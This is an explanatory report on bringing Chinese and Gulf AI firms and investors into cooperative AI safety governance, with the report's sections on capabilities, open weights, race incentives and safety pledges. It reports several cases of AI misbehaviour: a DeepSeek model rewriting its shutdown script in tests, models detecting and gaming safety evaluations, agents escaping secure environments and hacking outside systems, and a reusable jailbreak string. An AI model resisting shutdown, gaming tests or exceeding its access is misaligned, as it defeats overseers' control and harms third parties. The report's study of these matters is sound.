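# Bringing Chinese and Gulf AI firms and investors into cooperative AI governance

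## Which firms and investors are meant, and what would cooperation ask of them?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Few organisations can build them, because training takes a lot of compute, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Since 2023 governments and companies have tried to manage these models' risks together through summits, voluntary commitments and shared testing. American and European companies and governments have led most of this work. The leading Chinese developers and the state-backed firms and funds of the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia play a large part in the industry but are only marginally involved in these efforts.

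An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (its "weights") anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers use it through a website or a software interface. The difference matters for safety because a developer cannot recall weights once they are released, and the filters on its servers do not apply to copies run elsewhere. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and when it will hold back a model.

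### The Chinese developers

The table lists eight developers as they stood in early December 2026. The last column gives each model's global rank from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, as reported in Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026).

| Developer | Owner | Leading or latest language model | Are the weights open? | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Listed company (New York, Hong Kong) | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview | Yes, since November | No place reported |
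| Alibaba | Listed company (New York, Hong Kong) | Qwen4 Max | Open for the smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B | 15 |
| Tencent | Listed company (Hong Kong) | HY4 | Several earlier models are open | Below 20 |
| ByteDance | Private company | Doubao family | Main models closed; some smaller ones open | No place reported |
| DeepSeek | Founder Liang Wenfeng in control; part state-owned | V4.1 Flash | Yes | Below 20 |
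| Moonshot AI | Founders and outside investors, including Alibaba | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Not released as of late October | 13 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Listed company (Hong Kong) | GLM-5.4 | Open for its predecessor, GLM-5.3 | 16 |
| MiniMax | Listed company (Hong Kong) | M4 | Not yet | 12 |

Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are large internet companies that build AI models alongside other businesses. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax are younger and exist mainly to build models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of field notes from Shanghai's annual AI conference, describes it as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model. The notes also report that central and local governments are seeking shares in start-ups, and that firms with plans abroad often resist because state ownership can hurt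 them in foreign markets.

The list is provisional. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American frontier developers with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones, and StepFun, Xiaomi and Ant Group all have models in or near the same part of the ranking. But Graylin and colleagues found far fewer models on show in Shanghai in July 2026 than the hundred or more a year earlier. Any arrangement that names particular firms would therefore need a way to add and drop members.

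Chinese firms are also less settled on openness than the country's reputation for open models suggests. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, used to call open-source AI a "wealth trap", but the company released the weights of an ERNIE 5.5 model in early November, according to ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026). TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026) reports a second release later that month. MiniMax has been more cautious with M4 and plans to publish the weights only after internal and third-party safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026).

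### How far behind the American leaders

Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold the top ten places on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a composite of tests in knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65. ITHome's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026) reported on 5 December that two Chinese models, MiniMax M4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, each score 47. The gap is 18 points, up from 4 in January, according to Huxiu.

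Part of that widening comes from a change in the index. In late October Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version with more long, multi-step tasks, and 60% of the score now rests on private test sets or held-out answers, which developers cannot easily train towards. With the new version, the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. (The firm counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although Moonshot had not yet released the weights.) But between late October and early December, the best American score on the new version rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one, a difference that the change of test cannot explain.

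Other measures gave a much narrower gap only months earlier. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and in October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned China Daily, gave about 3%. By comparison, 18 points out of 65 is a gap of more than a quarter. The figures come from different tests, and the two smaller ones predate the American releases of November, so they do not contradict one another outright, but any single figure for the gap depends on the test chosen.

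Estimates in months also put American models ahead. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) put the American lead at under three months in mid-2025, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, warned in November 2026 that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. The gap is largest on long tasks that a model has to carry out by itself. When the new index appeared, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on its autonomous research tasks and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%. But one good release can close much of the gap on a given test. MiniMax M4, released five weeks later, scored 43% on the research tasks, up from below 1% for its predecessor.

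Compute may matter more than the scores in any one month. Huxiu cites an estimate by the Center for Technology & Statecraft that OpenAI and Anthropic will each control the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips by the end of 2026. That is five times the compute of ByteDance's model-building team and more than 36 times that of DeepSeek.

Baidu no longer appears to be among the leading Chinese model builders, though its exact rank is unclear. It was the first large Chinese technology company to answer ChatGPT with its own chatbot, in March 2023, and foreign discussions of Chinese AI still tend to name it first. But none of the nine Chinese models Huxiu names in its account of the ranking is Baidu's, although absence from such a list is weaker evidence than a low score. The model Baidu opened in November is also fairly small, with 280 billion parameters against 2.74 trillion for MiniMax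 M4. Baidu still matters to governance because it deploys AI on a large scale and has its own cloud business and chips.

### The Gulf firms and funds

Gulf firms and investors build models, host the data centres on which models run, and finance other people's laboratories. No Gulf developer competes with the companies at the top of the ranking, so the Gulf's weight in AI comes from hosting and financing.

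| Body | Who stands behind it | Main role |
|---|---|---|
| G42 (Abu Dhabi) | Technology group chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser | Hosting; also builds models |
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Investment company that G42 and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala founded in 2024 | Financing |
| Technology Innovation Institute (Abu Dhabi) | Government research institute | Building: the open-weight Falcon models |
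| MBZUAI (Abu Dhabi) | Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, a state-funded university | Building: the open-weight K2 models; research |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | Company that the Public Investment Fund launched in 2025 | Hosting; also builds Arabic-language models |
| Public Investment Fund (Saudi Arabia) | Sovereign wealth fund chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman | Financing |

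Builders, hosts and financiers have different powers. A builder decides what to test and whether to release. A host knows which customers rent its chips and can cut them off, but it may know little about the models they train. G42, for example, is building Stargate UAE, a data centre complex in Abu Dhabi in which OpenAI is a partner. A financier is further removed from the models. MGX holds stakes in several American laboratories, and a shareholder can ask questions or attach conditions to its money but may never see a test result.

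It makes sense to ask DeepSeek to publish the results of dangerous-capability tests, but that request would hardly apply to MGX, an investor. The Technology Innovation Institute and MBZUAI could publish such results, but their models are not the ones that cause the most concern.

### A ladder of cooperation

"Cooperative governance" can mean anything from a joint seminar to a treaty. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, defines the closely related term "coordinated governance" as cooperation on evaluation, verification, incident response and capacity building, with clear divisions of responsibility. It is more useful here to rank forms of cooperation on a ladder of five rungs, each generally requiring participants to reveal or give up more than the one below.

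**Exchanging research** is the least demanding form of cooperation. One example is the World Internet Conference report, to which staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax contributed alongside researchers from the University of Cambridge and the French non-profit SaferAI. The report commits none of them to anything and states that it does not represent the position of any institution or country.

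**Publishing a safety framework** lets others hold a firm to its commitments. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy that sorts each new model into one of three tiers, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control (an AI system acting outside human direction when people cannot readily correct or stop it). The tier depends on how the model compares with the strongest open-weight model and with the best closed ones. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that in the top tier, DeepSeek may release a model's weights only if it has documented evidence that the model is sufficiently far below its red lines. DeepSeek's own ethics committee judges that evidence.

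**Reporting incidents** means disclosing failures that a firm might prefer to keep quiet. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Graylin and colleagues note that the defence used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 after an American model refused to help, so the incident involved both American and Chinese models. An incident channel, an agreed way to report serious accidents or misuse, would let developers in both countries learn from such a case directly. It would first need shared definitions of incidents and their severity. Few governments have the domestic reporting systems to support such a channel. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

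**Joint or mutually recognised testing** goes further, because an outsider examines the model or one country accepts another's results. Some outside testing already happens within China, which offers a starting point. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, recently evaluated a DeepSeek model and found that it tried to rewrite its own shutdown script at a rate of 40% without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them. Mutual recognition would require American and Chinese evaluators to accept each other's results, which would take common test suites and some confidence in the testers. Several people whom Graylin and colleagues met in Shanghai raised, unprompted, the idea of an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

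**Agreed limits on development** would require rivals to slow down or stop. The nearest examples so far are proposals and decisions by single companies. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January for safety reasons, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a "rate limit" on AI systems that help build their own successors. A company can reverse its own pause at any time. An agreed limit would require several developers to hold back at once, and each would want proof that the others were doing so. The World Internet Conference's five proposed mechanisms cover testing, verification, incidents, the handling of agents and open models, and capacity building, but not limits on development.

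Hosts and financiers can take part at most levels of cooperation, but indirectly. A data-centre operator could report misuse of its chips or refuse to rent them for a training run that breaks an agreed limit. A fund could invest only in AI developers that have published a safety framework.

### Who engages whom

Rival companies, governments and non-profits can all engage Chinese and Gulf AI firms and investors. Rival companies understand the technical problems best and can deal with one another. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a self-regulatory organisation for American developers, which Graylin and colleagues think could later be adopted more widely. Governments can make rules binding and open or close markets; 29 of them signed the founding agreement of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026. Non-profits such as Concordia AI have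 no such power, but they can test models and convene meetings when official relations are poor.

A firm and its government have different concerns and can offer a foreign partner different things. A developer controls its tests, staff and release decisions, while the state controls the law under which it works, including what it may send abroad. In July the heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin and colleagues that they felt no official pressure to close their models. The same month, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on advanced models. The laboratories may not have been informed, officials may have disagreed among themselves, or the planned controls may have been narrower than they sounded. In each case, a foreign partner who asked only the firms would have learned only part of the Chinese position.

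Their priorities differ as well. By the same account, Chinese regulators focus on information security and on keeping AI-generated content within state rules, while laboratories mostly treat safety as a compliance issue. In July, according to the field notes, loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities. DeepSeek's December policy lists it as one of four main risks, which suggests either that firms are changing quickly or that priorities vary between firms.

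In the Gulf, firms and the state are less separate, because the people who chair the main firms and funds also hold high office. State leaders hear almost at once what is discussed with G42 or the Public Investment Fund. But a contract with G42 does not bind the UAE, so an American supplier or regulator may need both a contract with the company and an agreement with the state.

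## Why would AI safety efforts need these firms at all?

Negotiating with Chinese and Gulf AI firms and their governments is slow and politically difficult, so anyone who favors including these firms has to show what would go wrong without them. There are four separate arguments: an unsafe model can do harm in any country, nobody can recall model weights once a developer has released them, firms that hold back lose ground to firms that do not, and excluded firms may build rival standards. These arguments differ in strength and do not all apply to the same firms.

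### Harm that crosses borders

A criminal in one country can use a model built in another to attack a hospital in a third. Other countries therefore have an interest in how Chinese models behave if those models are capable enough to do serious damage.

The most detailed recent evidence is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek commissioned it for a fee agreed in advance, but had no say over the tests or the findings. The evaluators covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They tested the model with and without guardrails (extra filters a provider puts around a model) and compared it with its predecessor and models from Z.ai, Moonshot and OpenAI.

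In all five areas, the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models. It could help users find and exploit software vulnerabilities, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help with laboratory troubleshooting. But its defences were weaker, which can make a less capable model easier to misuse than a more capable one. When testers used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) and adapted them as they went, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, depending on the area.

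Concordia AI also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 leading developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which introduced the platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025. The platform combines standard benchmarks with red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Concordia AI published the 2026 results in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. The first-quarter report found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control stagnated. An August update reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched a second version of the platform three weeks earlier, so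 a change of method may explain part of the rise. Because the platform also covers American models, its results point to an industry-wide problem rather than a specifically Chinese one.

Outsiders usually know much less than this about a Chinese model. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, reviewed 857 releases by nine Chinese companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests privately. Chinese authorities also know more than they publish. The newsletter ChinAI describes tests by CAICT, a state research institute, that found high risks in Chinese models, but the institute anonymised most of the results.

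The cross-border argument therefore supports asking Chinese developers to publish test results and report incidents, since foreign governments cannot easily get that information otherwise. It is a weaker argument for agreed limits on development, because the most dangerous capabilities still appear first in American models.

### Models that recognise safety tests

Published test results are useful only if a model behaves roughly the same way in tests as in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, makes this less certain because the model may behave better when it recognises a test.

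In June 2026 Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, published measurements of evaluation awareness in several Chinese models. It used a version of an Anthropic test that places a model in a fictional scenario that threatens its goals or continued operation. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 scored 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17%, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. The lab attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning. The model's written reasoning identified the scenario as a fictional test, but the model did not consistently act on this. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest score, at nearly 80%. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models' scores had risen from near zero to close to American levels within a few months.

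A different method ranked the models differently. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, a company blog post, examined 2,544 runs of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The model referred to the evaluation set-up in about 61% of them, compared with 28% for Claude Sonnet 5, and sometimes mentioned a grader that did not exist. LatchBio counted mentions of a grader or reference answer, and reasoning about how the test was written, which differs from recognising that a scenario is fictional.

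The two rankings probably do not measure the same thing. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models from seven families in eight experiments and found at least three weakly related traits. Of 15 correlations between ways of measuring awareness, only one was statistically significant. A model's score on one test is therefore a poor guide to its score on another.

The same uncertainty affects the DeepSeek assessment. In its shutdown tests, Concordia AI frequently saw signs that the model recognized it was being tested, so the 40% rate at which the unguarded model rewrote shutdown scripts is hard to interpret. Recognizing a test might lead a model to behave unusually well, or to treat the scenario as fiction and act out a role in it.

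American and Chinese developers both face the problem of models detecting when they are being tested, so better test design is a natural subject for joint work. The problem also limits what joint testing can achieve for now, because two countries that recognised each other's results could each end up accepting a reassuring score from a model that had detected the test.

### Weights that nobody can recall

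The open-weights argument applies most directly to Chinese firms, because several of them release the weights of their strongest or nearly strongest models. In *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro and found that one fixed string of text could bypass its safeguards on many different queries. People with little skill could reuse the string at scale, and DeepSeek cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded.

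Open releases also limit how long American safeguards remain useful. Britain's AI Security Institute compared open and closed models on cyber tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the leading closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If an American developer restricts a cyber capability to approved users, anyone may be able to download a model with a similar capability about half a year later. Hall (2026), in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, likewise sees the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models as exposing the limits of safeguards that only developers control.

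One firm's release can also loosen the checks at another. As ChinaTechNews explains, DeepSeek's December policy sorts models into three tiers for each risk. A model goes in the lowest tier, and can be released under standard procedures, if it is less capable in that risk area than the strongest model already available for download. A stronger model needs a red-line analysis, risk mitigation and approval from the ethics committee. If a rival released a very capable open-weight model with few precautions, some of DeepSeek's future models would drop into the lowest tier without becoming any safer. The rule is partly reasonable, since a second dangerous model adds less risk than the first. But it means that a group gets less from its members' restraint if one leading open-weight developer is not a member.

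AI safety efforts can include these developers without asking them to close their models. Open weights let security teams run a model on their own machines, as Hugging Face's defenders did in July. Safety efforts could make a narrower request, that developers test each model without guardrails before release, as DeepSeek's policy already requires. Beijing's position may also still be open to influence. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the Chinese government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

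### Why firms cut corners in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is a well-known mathematical version of the argument about losing ground. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

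A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The model's solution is the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The expected loss is the added risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is *ε*/*n* with *n* teams. Gain and loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at total safety if that figure is above 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so lowering its own safety adds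 less to the risk of disaster, and every team chooses less safety.

More knowledge of rivals' progress can also raise the risk. If all capabilities are public, the leading team cuts its precautions just far enough to stay ahead of the team behind it. Its safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a close race is a dangerous one. For *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

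| What each team knows | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 67% |

Lower enmity greatly reduces the risk, which drops from 60% to 20% for five teams with no information if *e* falls to 0.5. The other two patterns have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and precautions barely slow them down (a high *μ*), extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. And when *μ* and enmity are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

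The model has mixed implications for inclusion. Chinese developers are already in the race, so inviting them to a safety forum does not add a team. Contact might lower enmity, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. But contact might also add danger by showing each side how close the other is. Public leaderboards already reveal much of this for released models, so the added danger would come mainly from information about unreleased models and training runs.

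The model fits the present industry badly in several ways. It assumes that there is a single winner and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but a trailing developer can do harm today by releasing weights. It treats capabilities as independent, although developers learn from one another's papers and products. It also assumes that safety only slows a team down, but a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* objected that a system may need some safety to work at all. The commenter also suggested adding a government regulator to the model. The authors mention unequal enmity, uncertain information and step-by-step decisions as possible refinements. The model is best read as an account of incentives, and its percentages are not forecasts.

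Some evidence suggests that these incentives are real. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that by July 2026 four leading American developers had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of them cited competitors. But competition is also a convenient excuse, and an American firm may worry most about another American firm. Some firms also still show unilateral restraint. Anthropic delayed a training run, and Liu reports that OpenAI said in November that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards.

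### A pause with one firm outside it

A hypothetical example with assumed numbers shows when an outsider matters. A coalition of leading developers pauses for 12 months, and when the pause begins an outsider is 6 months behind, measured at the coalition's normal pace. If the outsider keeps advancing at that pace, it catches up after 6 months and is 6 months ahead when the pause ends. But if much of its progress comes from copying the leaders, it might slow to half speed because they are producing nothing new to copy. It would then take 12 months to catch up, and the coalition would lose its lead but not fall behind.

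| Outsider's speed during the pause | Draws level after | Position at month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 6 months | 6 months ahead |
| Three-quarters | 8 months | 3 months ahead |
| Half | 12 months | Level |
| One-quarter | Not during the pause | 3 months behind |

The coalition falls behind only if the outsider's speed, as a share of the normal pace, exceeds its initial lag divided by the length of the pause. Here, with a 6-month lag and a 12-month pause, that threshold is one-half. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported a lag of about 8 months between the American and Chinese frontiers when it evaluated DeepSeek V4, which would raise the threshold to two-thirds. A lag of 4 months, the low end of the British estimate for cyber tasks, would lower it to one-third.

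The value of including the outsider therefore depends on how much it relies on the leaders. If the outsider can keep up its pace alone, it will take the lead during a year-long pause that excludes it, so the coalition has a strong reason to include it or not to pause at all. If the outsider would slow to a quarter of its pace, the coalition can pause without it and still be ahead at the end.

Nobody knows how fast these firms would advance if the leaders paused. Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, is one form of dependence on the leaders, but its extent is in dispute. The history of the gap does not settle the question, because a firm could stay about six months behind either by copying everything or by starting later and innovating at the leaders' pace. A pause would be the first real test. A firm that relied wholly on copying would probably advance quickly until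 it had absorbed the leaders' last models and then stall, a pattern that the assumption of a constant half speed does not capture.

Speed also depends on compute, which Gulf firms can supply. If a data-centre operator in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh rented the outsider enough chips to go from half speed to three-quarters, the outsider would catch up after 8 months instead of 12. The main reason to include Gulf firms is that, as hosts and investors, they can speed up or slow down other developers. The hazards of Falcon or K2 models are a minor reason.

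### Rival standards

Firms and governments outside Western-led efforts may set up their own. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, tension between the two countries had made the World AI Conference in July 2026 a crucial venue for Beijing to pitch an alternative model of AI development. Governments signed WAICO's founding agreement the same month. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) noted that WAICO appeared while Chinese models still reflected political and ideological restrictions, and raised the concern that such standards could influence AI systems beyond China.

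In technical safety, though, the two rival sets of standards overlap. DeepSeek's policy refers to red lines from a risk framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Western developers also test for most of the risks it covers. The European AI Office selected Concordia AI as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on the qualifications of outside evaluators. Chinese and European specialists have evidently found common ground without any formal decision to include Chinese firms.

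The split is sharper over political content, where including Chinese firms could make things worse because a shared standard might have to accommodate Chinese rules on speech. The argument from rival standards is therefore the weakest of the four. It supports keeping evaluators in contact and agreeing on common tests, but it does not show that the developers themselves must join a Western-led body.

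### The case for a smaller group

Someone could accept much of the above and still prefer to leave Chinese firms out. Dangerous capabilities tend to appear first at a handful of American companies, so strict rules for those companies would cover the riskiest systems when the risk is highest. A few firms under one legal system, or several allied ones, can agree faster and check one another more easily. The American companies could also use some of their lead for safety work, and they have more compute to rebuild it. If their followers depend on copying their models or buying their allies' chips, the leaders can slow them down without their consent.

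A wider group, by contrast, can adopt only what its least willing member will accept. Firms that have published few test results might bargain for a weak duty to publish, then cite their membership as proof of responsibility. Replacing a weak rule that has broad support could be harder than introducing a strong one where none exists. Good practice can also spread without formal membership. The number of companies with a safety framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

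The record of the leading firms weakens the first part of this case. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how, in 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped supposedly secure internal environments, reached the internet and hacked into companies. According to a caption in *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), employees of both firms are reportedly worried that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely. Being few and ahead does not by itself make a group of firms safe. Still, the first response to these failures should be stronger outside oversight of American firms, which the United States could introduce without Chinese participation.

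The small group's bigger difficulty is that its lead is short. British and American estimates put it at four to eight months, after which open-weight developers can release comparable capabilities for free. Strict rules for the leaders would then protect the public for less than a year at a time, unless the followers turn out to be as dependent as opponents of including them hope.

Good design could partly address the worry about weak rules. The leading American firms could keep stricter rules for themselves and still join Chinese developers in a few minimum duties, such as reporting serious incidents and testing models with their guardrails removed before releasing the weights. The risk is that firms and governments come to treat the minimum as enough. No arrangement of this kind has run long enough to show whether they would.

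## What have Chinese firms promised, and have they kept their word?

Shared minimum duties would achieve little if firms accepted and then ignored them. Chinese developers have been signing voluntary safety pledges since May 2024, so outsiders can already compare some promises with conduct. The comparison is difficult because most of the leading Chinese firms signed only a domestic pledge, which is vaguer than the international one, and a firm can keep a vague promise while publishing almost nothing.

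### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, usually called the Seoul commitments. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among them, and two were from the UAE. Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, said in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) that work towards artificial general intelligence brought a responsibility to ensure safety. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, says that the organisers had also approached other Chinese companies before the summit, and does not think their absence necessarily showed a lack of interest.

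Two more Chinese firms, MiniMax and 01.ai (a start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee), signed on 7 February 2025, along with Nvidia and the American developer Magic (MLex, 2025). That made 20 signatories, three of them Chinese. Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek had still not signed.

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Zhipu had almost nine months to write one. MiniMax and 01.ai signed three days before the deadline, so it would be harsh to blame them for missing it, but the promise still applied after the summit.

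The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains eight commitments on managing risks, accountability and openness. Signatories also affirm good practices, such as protecting unreleased model weights from theft and encouraging outsiders to report flaws. But firms keep a lot of discretion, because they set their own risk thresholds and may withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society.

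Another gap is that the commitments cover only frontier AI, defined as models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Any developer that trails the leaders could argue that the commitments do not yet apply to it, including MiniMax, whose best model is well behind the leading American ones. Neither MiniMax nor Z.ai appears to have made this argument.

### The AIIA commitments

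In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge, the state-backed China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), or AIIA commitments. The signatories were Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.ai, ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, Ant Group, 360, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI company. Of the eight leading Chinese developers, only Moonshot did not sign, and it did not sign in Seoul either.

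The signatories promised to appoint a safety team and a responsible leader, test models, protect data, secure their infrastructure, be more open about their models, and do safety research. Singer thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the text, because the wording is very close and in places identical. The two texts differ most on what happens when a model turns out to be dangerous.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments |
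|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Firms define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how they chose it, give specific examples and monitor how close a model is to it (II) | Firms "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines" (I) |
| Outside testing | Firms should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", for example from independent testers or their home governments (I), and explain what part outsiders play, if any (VIII) | Red-teaming experts test models before release or update; no mention of whether they work outside the firm (II) |
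| Stopping development | Firms develop and deploy a model further only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold; in the extreme they do neither (IV) | No such promise |
| Publication | Firms publish a safety framework and report on how they carry it out (VII) | Firms disclose their safety measures and each model's capabilities, limits and risks (V) |
| Open-weight models | No separate clause | Firms take "appropriate safety measures" for open-source releases (I) |

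Thresholds matter most because the promise to stop depends on them. If a firm publishes a threshold and an outside evaluator finds that a model has crossed it, the firm has to fix the model, hold it back or openly break its promise. Outsiders can't check a model against a private "baseline". The AIIA commitments include no promise to stop, so a signatory could find a serious danger, record it properly and go ahead with the model without breaking them.

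The difference on outside testing is smaller than it looks in the table, because "as appropriate" lets the firm decide. The AIIA commitments are arguably firmer on timing, since they call for tests before every update as well as every release. But these tests are meant to focus mainly on general reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. The commitments do not mention attacks with biological or chemical weapons.

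Singer suggests that Beijing wanted AI to support the economy, and that red lines could have looked like overregulation when officials were still worried about the effects of an earlier crackdown on technology firms. A simpler explanation may also be true. The Alliance needed a text that all 17 firms could sign, and a telecoms operator and a face-recognition company have little use for a clause about abandoning a frontier model.

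The exact wording of the promises is also uncertain. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) quotes promises of continuous testing and "alignment checks" throughout a model's life. These phrases do not appear in the English text compared here, so more than one version or translation may be in circulation. The passages quoted from the two texts include no promise to stop.

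### The 2025 revision and DeepSeek's absence

A revised text appeared under the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. CnAISDA is a network of Chinese institutions presented abroad as China's counterpart to an AI safety institute. The revision added a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, under which firms would share experience in identifying, assessing and reducing risks.

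The 2025 revision also changed the sixth commitment. The 2024 text referred to "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and in robots. The revision replaced that phrase with a call for firms to assess how people might misuse AI in high-risk settings. On paper, this moved the commitments closer to foreign frameworks on misuse but further from them on loss of control. The revised text still had no red lines, no requirement for outside testers and no promise to stop.

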